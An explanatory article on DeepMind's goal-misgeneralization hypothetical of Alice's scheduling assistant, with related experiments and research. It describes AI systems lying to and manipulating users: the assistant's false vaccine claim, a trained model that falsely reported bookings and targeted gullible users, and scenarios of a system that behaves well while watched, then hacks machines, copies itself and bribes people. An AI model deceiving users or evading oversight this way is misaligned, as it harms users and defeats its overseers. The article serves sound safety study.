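# The Pandemic Meeting Scheduler: DeepMind's Hypothetical of Goal Misgeneralization

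## The story of Alice's scheduling assistant

The misaligned scheduler is a hypothetical example from AI safety research; nobody built or tested it. In the example, an AI assistant learns to book social engagements in restaurants for a woman named Alice. When a pandemic makes her want to stay at home, the assistant keeps booking restaurants and talks her into going out. Seven researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the example in October 2022 to illustrate goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct.

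*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tells the story in a few paragraphs and three invented dialogues. Much of the earlier work on AI systems with wrong goals had dealt with faulty specifications. A specification is whatever scores a system's behaviour in training, such as a formula called a reward function or a person's ratings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 Google DeepMind report, describes a standard case from a boat-racing game, where the designers rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course. The program repeatedly circled a loop of targets instead of finishing the race. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well under a flawed specification without doing what the designers wanted, and the natural fix is a better scoring rule. Alice's assistant goes wrong even though the scoring is fine.

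### What the assistant learned

Developers train such an assistant rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The system produces responses, the specification scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. Shah and colleagues do not say exactly what scored the scheduler. The simplest possibility to imagine is that the score came from Alice's own reaction.

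Alice and the assistant's first dialogue takes place before COVID-19. Alice says she would love to catch up with Bob and asks for a meeting. The assistant offers to book a table at Thai Noodle for eleven the next morning. Alice says that sounds great and thanks it.

Alice's thanks in that exchange are accurate feedback, since she likes eating out with her friends and the assistant arranged it. Now suppose there are hundreds of exchanges like it. The designers' intended goal is "schedule Alice's meetings where she prefers", but "schedule Alice's meetings in restaurants" fits the record just as well. As long as Alice prefers restaurants, both goals lead to the same bookings and the same scores, so more training on similar requests would not separate them. That would require a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals lead to different actions, such as an evening when Alice had a sore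 throat and wanted to talk by phone. The training contained no such situation, and the assistant learned the restaurant goal.

The system's learned "goal" is the one that best describes what it does once the situation has changed. Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent that goal internally or to want anything.

### What it does in the pandemic

The pandemic then causes what machine learning researchers call a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system encountered in training and those it encounters later. Shah and colleagues describe two versions of what happens next, and both begin with the same request about Bob.

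In the version the designers hope for, the assistant asks whether Alice would like to meet in person or online. She chooses a video call, and the assistant agrees to set one up.

In the other version, the assistant offers Thai Noodle at eleven tomorrow, in the same words it used before the pandemic. Alice says no and asks for a video call. The assistant brings up the curry she has been missing and tells her she would surely enjoy the meeting more if she went. She says she would rather not get sick. The assistant tells her not to worry, because vaccinated people cannot get COVID. Alice says she didn't know that, and gives in.

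The claim about vaccination is false, and Shah and colleagues call it a lie, though it is debatable whether lying follows from the rest of the set-up. Their dialogue ends when Alice consents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* retells the story and adds that the user falls ill, which makes the harm plainer.

The assistant still understands Alice's request, can find a table, remembers what she likes to eat, and picks a reply that addresses her objection. If it had simply broken down, it might book the wrong day or produce gibberish, and Alice would notice and call Bob herself. Shah and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as potentially worse than a random failure because the assistant keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

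The story also depends on what the assistant knows. Shah and colleagues suppose that it would keep making restaurant reservations even if it knew that Alice preferred video calls, and might press her to go out even if it knew she would not like the consequences for her health. In the dialogue, she tells it her preference outright before it mentions the curry. If the assistant were booking restaurants because it had not heard of the pandemic, telling it the news would fix the problem, but Alice's assistant already knows about the pandemic and uses what it knows about her to try to change her mind.

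*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of hazards meant to help with technical standards for AI, uses the scheduler as its example of goal misgeneralization. It begins by supposing the chatbot has learned "that the user prefers meetings at a restaurant". Read literally, this is a mistaken belief about the user, which a single correction should remove. The catalogue then states the learned goal much as Shah and colleagues do, so the imprecise wording does little harm there, but a reader who stopped at the first line would think the failure was a false belief rather than a misgeneralized goal.

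Rohin Shah had told a milder version a year earlier in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021). After hearing an example from a video game, the interviewer, Lucas Perry, wanted one from the real world. Shah imagined training the language model GPT-3, first on examples and then on human feedback, to arrange meetings by email. Gmail then adds emoji reactions, and everyone starts choosing times by emoji poll. The assistant knows how the polls work, but in training it always scheduled by email, so it replies that it doesn't really know how to use these new polls and asks to do it the normal way.

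Shah said this would be a "flat out lie" by human standards, though to the system it might be only the sequence of words that gets a meeting scheduled by email. Shah did not know whether a real system would behave like this, and thought it quite possible that it would do the right thing. At worst, the damage would be a mild annoyance. In the 2022 story, the assistant again understands a new way of meeting and steers people away from it with a falsehood, but now somebody could catch a disease as a result.

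### The hypotheticals on either side

In the paper the scheduler comes in a section on catastrophic risk, between two other hypotheticals that ask much more of the reader's imagination.

The one before it is abstract. For any task, Shah and colleagues write, consider two AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The first does the task as its designers intended. The second pursues some other goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly, and so behaves well for as long as they are in a position to do so. In training the two act identically. Even a perfectly good specification gives them the same score, and nobody can tell from the scores which of them the training has produced. If it is the second, it will be working out how to escape human oversight. (The DeepMind blog post of 7 October 2022, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* by Shah, Krakovna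 and colleagues, includes this pair but not the scheduler.)

Shah and colleagues concede that such a deceptive system may seem exotic, and they offer the scheduler to show that similar problems could arise with more ordinary ones. The deceptive system has to understand that it has overseers and put on a performance for them. In training, Alice's assistant just books restaurants, which is what she wants. It misleads her only after circumstances change, and only about a lunch. A reader can accept this example without believing anything about machines that plot.

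In the next, more extreme hypothetical, titled "the superhuman hacker," a company trains a programming assistant to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that a human must accept before they take effect. Human programmers compare pairs of these and pick the one that better implements the feature they asked for. The company uses their choices to train a second model, which scores the assistant's work. The assistant becomes very good at its job, but the goal it has learned is for people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code.

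It also has access to the internet. It works out from its reading that it is a neural network, and that the researchers who monitor it would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. It then finds better ways of getting clicks. Once it is confident that it will not be noticed, it breaks into other computers to run copies of itself. The copies steal billions of dollars, which are used to bribe people to merge pull requests regardless of their contents. Anyone who tries to stop it has their bank account emptied. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible and do not expect it to happen as written. They claim only that they know of no concrete technical reason why such a catastrophe could not happen.

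In this case, the situation changes because the system comes to understand more, not because of an outside event like a pandemic. It can now carry out a plan that was beyond its abilities in training.

Google DeepMind has since changed the programming story, making it a less pure example of goal misgeneralization. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's account of its safety plans, the programming assistant's reward depends on how many of its pull requests go into use, which favours code with faults that reviewers miss. Because this specification is flawed, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both contribute to the outcome. The paper reports that examples of goal misgeneralization existed, but that it had not yet been seen to produce long-horizon goals, which a system pursues through extended plans like the hacker's. Alice's scheduling assistant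 can go wrong without a flawed specification or an extended plan.

### Features that never changed in training

Because the example comes from everyday life, the harm is only an unwise lunch, not a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues therefore need a further step to connect the scheduler to the subject of their section. They find it in the conditions that stayed constant while the assistant was learning.

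The absence of a pandemic was a fixed feature of the assistant's training. A learned goal can come to depend on such a feature without anyone noticing, because training never tests the dependence. There are always many fixed features. Shah and colleagues mention that there is no major world war, that clean water is cheap and fairly plentiful in developed countries, and that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. Any of these could change. One remedy they discuss is to train on more varied situations, but someone would first have to think of the variations. A developer working in 2018 would have needed to include a pandemic and all the other possible changes, which nobody could list in full.

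*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, argues that continual learning makes little difference to the problem, even though the pandemic would soon become part of the assistant's experience. Whenever a system acts, that moment can be treated as the test and everything before it as the training, and a bad enough action might put the system beyond further correction. Alice's assistant has a milder version of this problem. She ends the conversation reassured, so if the assistant learned from her reactions, it would take her "okay then" as approval of what it had just told her about vaccines. From then on, the feedback would be wrong as well.

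Shah and colleagues suggest how failures like the scheduler's could lead to catastrophe. In a world with many powerful AI systems, a change in one previously fixed feature might make a few of them fail. Those failures would move the world further from the conditions the remaining systems were trained on, causing more of them to fail, and so on in a cascade. The paper gives no worked example, but suppose the scheduling assistants of a whole city kept its restaurants full through an epidemic. Infections would rise, and the software that allots hospital beds would face demand unlike any in its training. If that software had also learned a goal that matched its designers' only in ordinary winters, its mistakes would change conditions for a third system.

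Shah and colleagues made this argument in a single sentence and did not estimate how likely a cascade is. The likelihood depends largely on how many of the features fixed during training matter to learned goals. The scheduler's goal matches Alice's wishes only while there is no pandemic, but the price of water presumably makes no difference to it. If most fixed features are like the price of water, one change will seldom set off another. Shah and colleagues did not know the proportion, and they asked for experiments that would vary such features after training to measure how often goal misgeneralization follows.

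## Why the fault is said to lie in the goal, and whether lying follows

Goal misgeneralization is one diagnosis of the scheduler's failure, but the same conversation with Alice might support a different one. Shah and colleagues set three conditions for goal misgeneralization. In the new situation, the system must have the capabilities the intended goal requires, its behaviour must not fit that goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal.

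### The definition applied to Alice's assistant

Shah and colleagues provisionally call a system capable of a task if it would need little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The tuning might be a reworded prompt or extra training on a few examples. Alice's assistant can already interpret a request, propose a time and make an arrangement, so a few examples of video calls would presumably be enough. However, the story never shows this version of the assistant setting one up. If it had no means of doing so, it would lack the capability and the definition would not apply. Shah and colleagues added the capability condition to an earlier definition by Di Langosco and colleagues, which required only goal-directed behaviour that earned a low reward.

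A system's behaviour fits a goal if the system does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Alice asks for a video call and ends up with a table at Thai Noodle, so the assistant's behaviour fits "schedule Alice's meetings in restaurants" rather than "schedule Alice's meetings where she prefers". Shah and colleagues want the unintended goal to be a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the best possible. Otherwise, any mistake could be described as success at the goal of making that mistake. A single conversation isn't enough to identify the goal, since the assistant's behaviour also fits "get Alice out of the house" and "keep Thai Noodle busy".

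The table sets out why training could produce either goal.

| Situation | Action under the intended goal | Action under the learned goal | Score in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | Book a restaurant | Book a restaurant | The same for both |
| During the pandemic | Set up a video call | Book a restaurant | None, because the situation never arose |

Let *s* be the specification, *D* the training conversations, *f*₁ a system with the intended goal and *f*₂ a system with the restaurant goal. Then *s*(*f*₁, *D*) = *s*(*f*₂, *D*), so the training algorithm cannot use the score to choose between them. According to Shah and colleagues, which system training produces depends on chance, such as the random numbers the system starts from, and on inductive biases, an algorithm's built-in tendencies to find some solutions rather than others.

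Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous when two different objectives make the same behaviour best in every training situation. In such an environment, a training method with no bias between equally capable systems may produce one that pursues the wrong objective outside training. Real algorithms do have biases, and nobody knows whether these would make the restaurant goal more or less likely in Alice's case. The result therefore shows that the restaurant goal is possible, but does not establish how likely it is.

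Shah and colleagues do not need an inner representation of the goal because their approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had goals. In an interview quoted in Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the scheduler paper, conceded that researchers cannot say such a system has learned a goal: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." Whether the system has learned a goal or is following a wrong heuristic matters a good deal for the lie, but not for the restaurant bookings.

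### Lost competence

The pandemic did break real AI systems, mostly in less dramatic ways. In March 2020, shoppers began clearing shelves of toilet paper, hand gel and eggs. The grocery-delivery company Instacart used a model to predict whether a shop would have an item in stock, and a metric for checking those predictions fell from 93% to 61%. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company retrained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, updated its predictions every hour instead of every three, and adjusted its settings. By June the metric was back to about 85%.

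Instacart's model got worse at its job, whereas Alice's assistant is still good at getting her into a restaurant. This distinction is not firm, however. One could say that the stock model kept competently predicting what shelves would hold in an ordinary month. A short retraining restored most of its accuracy, so it arguably had the capability as well. It falls outside the definition only because the definition requires a non-trivial task, and Shah and colleagues are willing to count some image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization. Hadshar points out that in practice a wrong goal often looks like lost competence. For example, a system that has learned to look for rulers in photographs of tumours will seem bad at diagnosing cancer.

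The scheduler differs from the stock model mainly in how it responds to resistance. Alice objects twice, and each time the assistant changes its argument but pursues the same outcome. Its persuasion is therefore the best evidence that it has a goal at all, and also the part of the story that most needs defending.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that rates those results. Improving the predictions should reduce failures of competence, so a better model of shoppers would have helped Instacart. But if the ratings are wrong, the same improvement makes the system better at pursuing the wrong goal. Alice's assistant, for example, would become more persuasive if it had a better model of her.

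### Missing information

Shah and colleagues stipulate that the assistant knows what Alice prefers, so ignorance of her preferences cannot explain its behavior. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, similarly distinguishes misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, from a mistake. Its example of a mistake is a normally funny joke about death told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it, so the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

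"Knowing" here covers anything that researchers could in principle detect in the system's internal activity, even if the system could not put it into words. Alice's assistant is a simpler case because she states her wishes outright, though with a real assistant, somebody would still have to check that it had understood her wishes.

### A flawed specification

A fault in the scoring is harder to rule out, because Alice ends the pandemic conversation by accepting the lie with "Okay then". Suppose the specification gave the assistant a point whenever she finished satisfied. The assistant deserved every point it earned this way before the pandemic, but the same rule also gives it a point for the lie. A critic could say that the specification had always been "get Alice to agree" and that the assistant did exactly what it was scored on. If the specification was instead "do what Alice would approve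 of if she knew the facts", the lie scores badly and the scoring was not at fault. Both specifications would have given the same scores before the pandemic, so those earlier conversations can't show which one was used.

Researchers often call a failure of the specification "outer misalignment" and a failure in what the system learns from it "inner misalignment". Rohin Shah later quizzed more than ten full-time alignment researchers on these terms, using two scenarios. In the first, programmers reward an AI system for useful pull requests and judge every one correctly during training. Once deployed, the system builds farms where captive humans spend all day merging pointless changes to the code. The second scenario is the same, except that the system was already planning this during training and wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust. Most of the researchers called the first scenario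 outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second only adds detail to the first, so if the second is clearly inner misalignment, the first must be either inner or ambiguous.

Shah explained that whether the failure is inner or outer depends on feedback nobody gave. If the specification was the programmers' judgement of how useful the code was, the farms would have scored badly, and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a human would merge the change, the farms would have scored well, and the failure is outer. The two readings of Alice's "Okay then" differ in the same way. Shah and colleagues had met this problem in one of their own examples, the language model InstructGPT, which they left undecided because they did not know which answers its human raters would have preferred.

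One way to classify the failure is to look only at the feedback the system received in training. Alice's thanks for her restaurant bookings were accurate, so on this approach the scheduler is a case of goal misgeneralization. A good argument for this approach is that a reward nobody gave cannot have shaped the system. It also suggests a remedy, which is better feedback if the training feedback was bad and more varied training if the system generalized badly. But somebody still has to decide what counts as good feedback. If it should reward only good bookings made for the right reasons, then even Alice's sincere thanks did not meet that standard. Shah concluded that researchers should stop trying to sort every failure into one of the two categories.

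*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* keeps two sources of misalignment but defines them so they can overlap. Specification gaming still requires a flawed specification. Goal misgeneralization requires only an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad results elsewhere, whether or not the specification is correct. The restaurant goal therefore counts as goal misgeneralization whatever Alice says at the end. If her approval was the specification, it may also be specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also allows one system to have both faults. However, it often attributes misspecified goals to under-specification, which DeepMind's definitions treat as a cause of goal misgeneralization.

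So the diagnosis of a wrong goal holds up for the bookings if one judges the specification by its feedback in training.

### From a wrong booking to a lie

A system with the restaurant goal will make bad bookings, but it won't necessarily argue with anyone. The rest of the conversation follows only if the assistant treats a restaurant meeting as an outcome to bring about, can predict what will sway Alice, and hasn't learned honesty or obedience strongly enough to stop it.

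If training had given the assistant only a habit of offering a table whenever Alice mentions a friend, that would explain its first reply in the pandemic. But once Alice had said no and asked for a video call, the habit would give it no reason to press her. It would probably comply, and she would lose only a few seconds. Training doesn't seem to have taught it to argue either, since Alice accepts the first offer in the one training conversation in the paper.

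Ngo and colleagues describe the stronger property that the story depends on. A system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours. Shah and colleagues' definition requires much less. An assistant that ignored Alice's reply and booked the table anyway would satisfy their definition without trying to change her mind.

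Their clearest example of such planning is PlaNet, an agent that generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and refines its plan. A single network without these separate parts might do something similar internally. In a simple car-racing game, for example, networks trained only by trial and error learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product. Ngo and colleagues leave open how much existing networks plan this way, but they expect planning to become more common because it makes good use of limited data and developers will build systems that can do it.

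Hadshar found the evidence thinner in the 2023 review, for which Hadshar's team interviewed six researchers who all worked on existential risk from AI. Every example of goal misgeneralization that Hadshar found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and showed only how the system behaved. Krakovna described the evidence for goal-directedness as weaker and more uncertain. These doubts come from people who take the danger seriously, but they concern the systems of 2023, and AI agents have become much more capable since. The scheduler also needs less goal-directedness than the power-seeking systems that worried the interviewees, because it only has to pursue one outcome for two or three replies.

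It is easier to accept that the assistant could predict what would persuade Alice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers correct more often. Ngo and colleagues list convincing others among the subgoals that would help with almost any final goal. Still, a persuasive reply is weak evidence of planning, because a language model was trained on many conversations in which one friend persuades another to go out to lunch, and the remark about the curry could be an imitation of them.

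The claim about vaccines could also be an honest error. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if no other answer is more probable under the system's own model of the world, given what it has observed. The assistant's answer to Alice was untruthful, but it was dishonest only if, under the assistant's own model, vaccinated people were more likely than not to be able to catch COVID. Shah and colleagues stipulate that it lied. One could test a real assistant by asking it the same question in a conversation that didn't involve choosing a restaurant. If it gave the same wrong answer there, it would need better medical information, and the episode would be little evidence about its goals.

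The premise that nothing stops the assistant seems to me the weakest of the three.

Developers normally train an assistant to follow instructions and tell the truth, and both apply in every conversation it has. Alice's reply, "No, please arrange a video call", is about as plain as an instruction can be. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French, as evidence that learned goals can generalize well beyond training. But the goal that generalized in that case was following instructions, and an assistant with that goal would have arranged Alice's video call.

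They reply to this kind of hope that a learned goal of honesty may have loopholes. Suppose a system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its version of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will find some that meet its standard but not ours. This worry is reasonable, but it would lead us to expect a different conversation with Alice. A slightly different version of honesty would allow the remark about the curry, which may well be true and still influences her. To allow a flat falsehood about vaccines, the system's version of honesty would have to differ from ours much more.

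Friedl and colleagues give a more general reason not to rely on learned honesty. They prove that if a training method depends only on behaviour and does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, it cannot guarantee an honest one, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers that its evaluator would judge to be true. Those answers differ from honest ones when the evaluator is mistaken, and Alice, by her own account, did not know the facts about vaccination. But the theorem does not imply that the lie is probable.

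Whether the assistant would lie also depends on how strongly it values booking a restaurant. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that some degree of misalignment in AI systems would be unsurprising, but that an argument for human disempowerment needs misalignment in a much stronger sense. One candidate is that a system values some goal so highly that achieving it could outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humanity. In the scheduler's case, the restaurant goal would have to outweigh honesty, obedience and Alice's health. The assistant's training conversations give no reason to expect that, but they also never taught it which should take priority, because booking a restaurant never conflicted with any of the three.

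### A booking assistant that learned to lie

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a real language model that came to behave much like the scheduler. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model further on the users' positive and negative ratings. In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.

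Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and steered users away from booking instead. In a separate simulated therapy setting, it learned to single out gullible users even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the rest.

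These results support two premises behind Alice's story, that a model can learn which users it can sway and that its earlier safety training may not prevent this. But the simulated users rewarded the lies, which makes this specification gaming, whereas Alice's assistant had received only accurate feedback when it first misled her. The two cases would be alike only if the assistant were trained further on reactions like her "Okay then."

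DeepMind's safety plan includes a hypothetical in which an AI system wants a city built to its own design, talks the planners into it and fabricates polls to show public support. The plan suggests, as one possible cause, that training had occasionally rewarded the system for changing people's minds. Alice's assistant has no such training history, so it has to discover, the first time she refuses to go to a restaurant, that misleading her is a way to get her there.

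## The experiments published with the story

The paper that introduced the scheduler also describes systems that researchers had trained by 2022, which are the evidence that goal misgeneralization happens. They range from a language model doing sums to a cartoon figure that should be chasing a coin. An appendix adds a toy problem small enough to work by hand. This problem most resembles the scheduler, since it also involves an assistant that makes bookings for Alice.

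### Booking flights for Alice

The toy assistant chooses flights by score. It multiplies a flight's cost, number of stops and number of night flights each by its own weight, then adds the results. The three weights amount to its goal, and it has to infer them from Alice's past choices. Each choice rules out any weights that would have scored a rejected flight above the one she took.

Alice's weights for price, stops and night flights are [−1, −5, −3]. She dislikes all three, stops the most and price the least. The weights [1, −5, 2] describe someone who dislikes stops just as much but prefers higher prices and night flights. Shah and colleagues point out that both sets explain the same past choices. The flights in this table are made up to show how that can happen.

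| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night flights | Score under the intended weights | Score under the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice, A | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Past choice, B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −7 | −3 |
| Later choice, C | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Later choice, D | 6 | 0 | 1 | −9 | 8 |

Alice chose flight A over flight B, and both sets of weights rank A higher. They would also give the same ranking for any two daytime flights where one has an extra stop and the fares differ by less than 5, because the stop then outweighs the fare. But flights C and D have no stops, so the ranking depends only on cost and time of day. The intended weights rank C higher, while the learned weights favor D, the expensive night flight.

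The number of stops plays the same role here as restaurants do in the scheduler's training. It determined every recorded choice, so the record gave no evidence of Alice's other preferences. A single choice between a cheap non-stop flight and an expensive one would have ruled out the learned weights.

The toy does not show that a real system would end up with the odd weights. A developer who built in the assumption that people prefer to pay less would never get a positive weight on cost, however small the record. The toy assistant is also much easier to fix than the scheduler, since its goal consists of three numbers that anyone can read and change. And it does not converse with Alice, so it could not talk her into the night flight if she objected.

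### Gopher's redundant questions

Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is the trained system most similar to the scheduler. Shah and colleagues gave it a new task by few-shot learning, which means putting a few worked examples in the model's prompt without changing its parameters. The task was to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. Each of the ten examples had exactly two unknowns.

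The researchers then varied the number of unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked the user a question first, such as "What's 6?" The intended goal was to evaluate the expression and ask only for missing values, but the learned goal was to ask at least one question and then answer.

Gopher asks unnecessary questions, whereas Alice's assistant fails to ask whether she would like to meet in person or online. The causes are similar, since Gopher's examples always contained something to ask about and Alice had always wanted a restaurant.

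Gopher had learned to match the number of questions it asked to the number of unknowns in the expression, except that it always asked at least one. Its success with one and three unknowns is important because, if it had asked exactly two questions every time, its failure with zero unknowns could be put down to copying.

A reader who commented on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* found it awkward to say that a language model has goals, and thought this was just faulty pattern-matching. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but goal misgeneralization is defined only by behaviour. The complaint is a stronger objection to the comparison with Alice's story. Gopher asks one unnecessary question, "What's 6?", and nothing suggests that it would go to any trouble to ask it. A closer match for the scheduler would be a Gopher that invented a reason for asking questions when told to skip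 them.

### The agent that followed a bad guide

Another team at DeepMind produced the next example unintentionally. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes an agent, a program that acts in an environment, which learned skills from a companion. The agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional landscape with coloured spheres. It gained a point for entering the spheres in the right order and lost a point for entering a wrong one. The order changed from task to task, and nobody told the agent what it was. With five spheres, a random guess at the order would be right one time in twelve.

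The agent trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order, so following the bot earned it reward. Because the bot disappeared for stretches, the agent also had to remember the route, and it became very good at this. Every task had two equally rewarding routes, one the reverse of the other, and in 1,000 trials the agent always took the direction it had been shown. It could also follow a bot whose movements were half noise, though it had never encountered such a bot in training.

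Then the team had the bot visit the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it and kept repeating the wrong route after the bot had gone. In a harsher test, Shah and colleagues used an "anti-expert" bot that visits the spheres in the worst order. They report that an agent paired with this bot scored far worse than one moving at random. The agent had learned the goal of following its partner instead of the intended goal of visiting the spheres in the right order.

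The agent's rewards were among its inputs, so in principle it could easily have noticed that it was going to the wrong spheres. Alice's refusal gives her assistant similar evidence of a mistake. But the story stipulates that the assistant understands her, whereas the agent is only known to have received the information. The agent's training had also given it little reason to distrust a partner.

The team that built the agent said the result was unsurprising because the agent had only encountered near-perfect experts. They suggested training it with a mixture of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that it would learn whom to copy and when to explore alone.

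Another of the team's results complicates the diagnosis. In a small, flat world with four spheres, an agent that trained for long enough stopped relying on imitation, began testing possible orders for itself, and scored well with or without the bot. In the main experiments, the team wanted an imitator and kept widening the range of tasks as the agent improved, which stopped it from learning to do without the bot. If the intended goal is what the team rewarded, the agent learned the wrong goal, but if it is what the team was trying to build, the agent's fault was that it imitated indiscriminately.

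### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported a now-standard example of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still use it to explain the failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only thing worth points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere.

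The agent dodged the enemies as well as ever, generally ignored the coin, and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin was the intended goal, and going right had served just as well in training. ("Ignored" is a little too strong. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a player would who could not see it.)

The agent might have learned to head for the end wall, where the coin used to be, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached it, it went straight through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good each situation is, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. So one network could contain two different wrong goals, only one of which controlled its behaviour. Similar tests could also distinguish the scheduler's restaurant goal from a goal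 of getting Alice out of the house.

More varied training fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues reran the game with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and that agent learned to fetch the coin wherever it was.

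The 2% figure comes from CoinRun and may not apply to Alice, for whom it would mean a couple of phone calls in every hundred bookings. Producing those calls would only require including some days when she didn't want to go out, not foreseeing a pandemic. In another game, a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. Later work such as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes up the question of how much variety is enough.

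Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The goal could have been the colour or the shape, and neither reading was obviously right. When they then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The rewards didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the inductive biases of the algorithm or the network. The result doesn't indicate which goal such biases would favour in Alice's assistant.

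### Keys, shields and trees

The wrong goal in CoinRun was a place, but in other games it was a step toward the intended goal that the agent kept taking after it stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and locked chests, where the agent scored only by opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the round trying to pick up the keys it already owned, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

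Shah and colleagues' "monster gridworld" works on the same principle. The agent moves around a grid, gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. A shield protects it from one attack and destroys the attacker. In training rounds of 25 steps, monsters were always present and shields were worth collecting. In test rounds of 200 steps, there were eventually no monsters left, but the agent kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps switched almost entirely to apples once the monsters were gone.

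Monsters are always present in the short rounds, much as there is no pandemic while Alice's scheduler is being trained. But the monster agent causes the change itself by eliminating the monsters, and nobody tells it that conditions are different.

The "tree gridworld" has no separate training and testing phases. The agent scores by chopping down trees and keeps learning throughout. It learns to chop as fast as possible and wipes out the trees, though it would have scored higher by leaving enough of them to grow back. In the published version, the trees eventually return and the agent recovers. Shah and colleagues observe that if the rules were changed slightly so that extinct trees stayed extinct, the agent could never recover.

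The reader who objected to Gopher's "goals" thought this agent had done rather well because it made one bad mistake, learned from it, and ended up doing what its designers wanted. That seems to describe the published run accurately. The example's force comes from the variant, in which the agent has no chance to learn from its first mistake. Alice's case falls between the two, since she can recover from a bad lunch but perhaps not from the illness she caught there.

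### InstructGPT

Shah and colleagues left undecided whether their last example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, was a case of goal misgeneralization. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would explain how to steal from a grocery store if a user asked. At first sight, it had kept its skills but not the goal of being harmless.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained. About 40 contractors ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and InstructGPT learned to produce answers that the second model would score highly. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the contractors were to put helpfulness first. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation, because those were what Ouyang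 and colleagues "really care about". They also acknowledge that they let the model give harmful answers on request and left refusal for later work.

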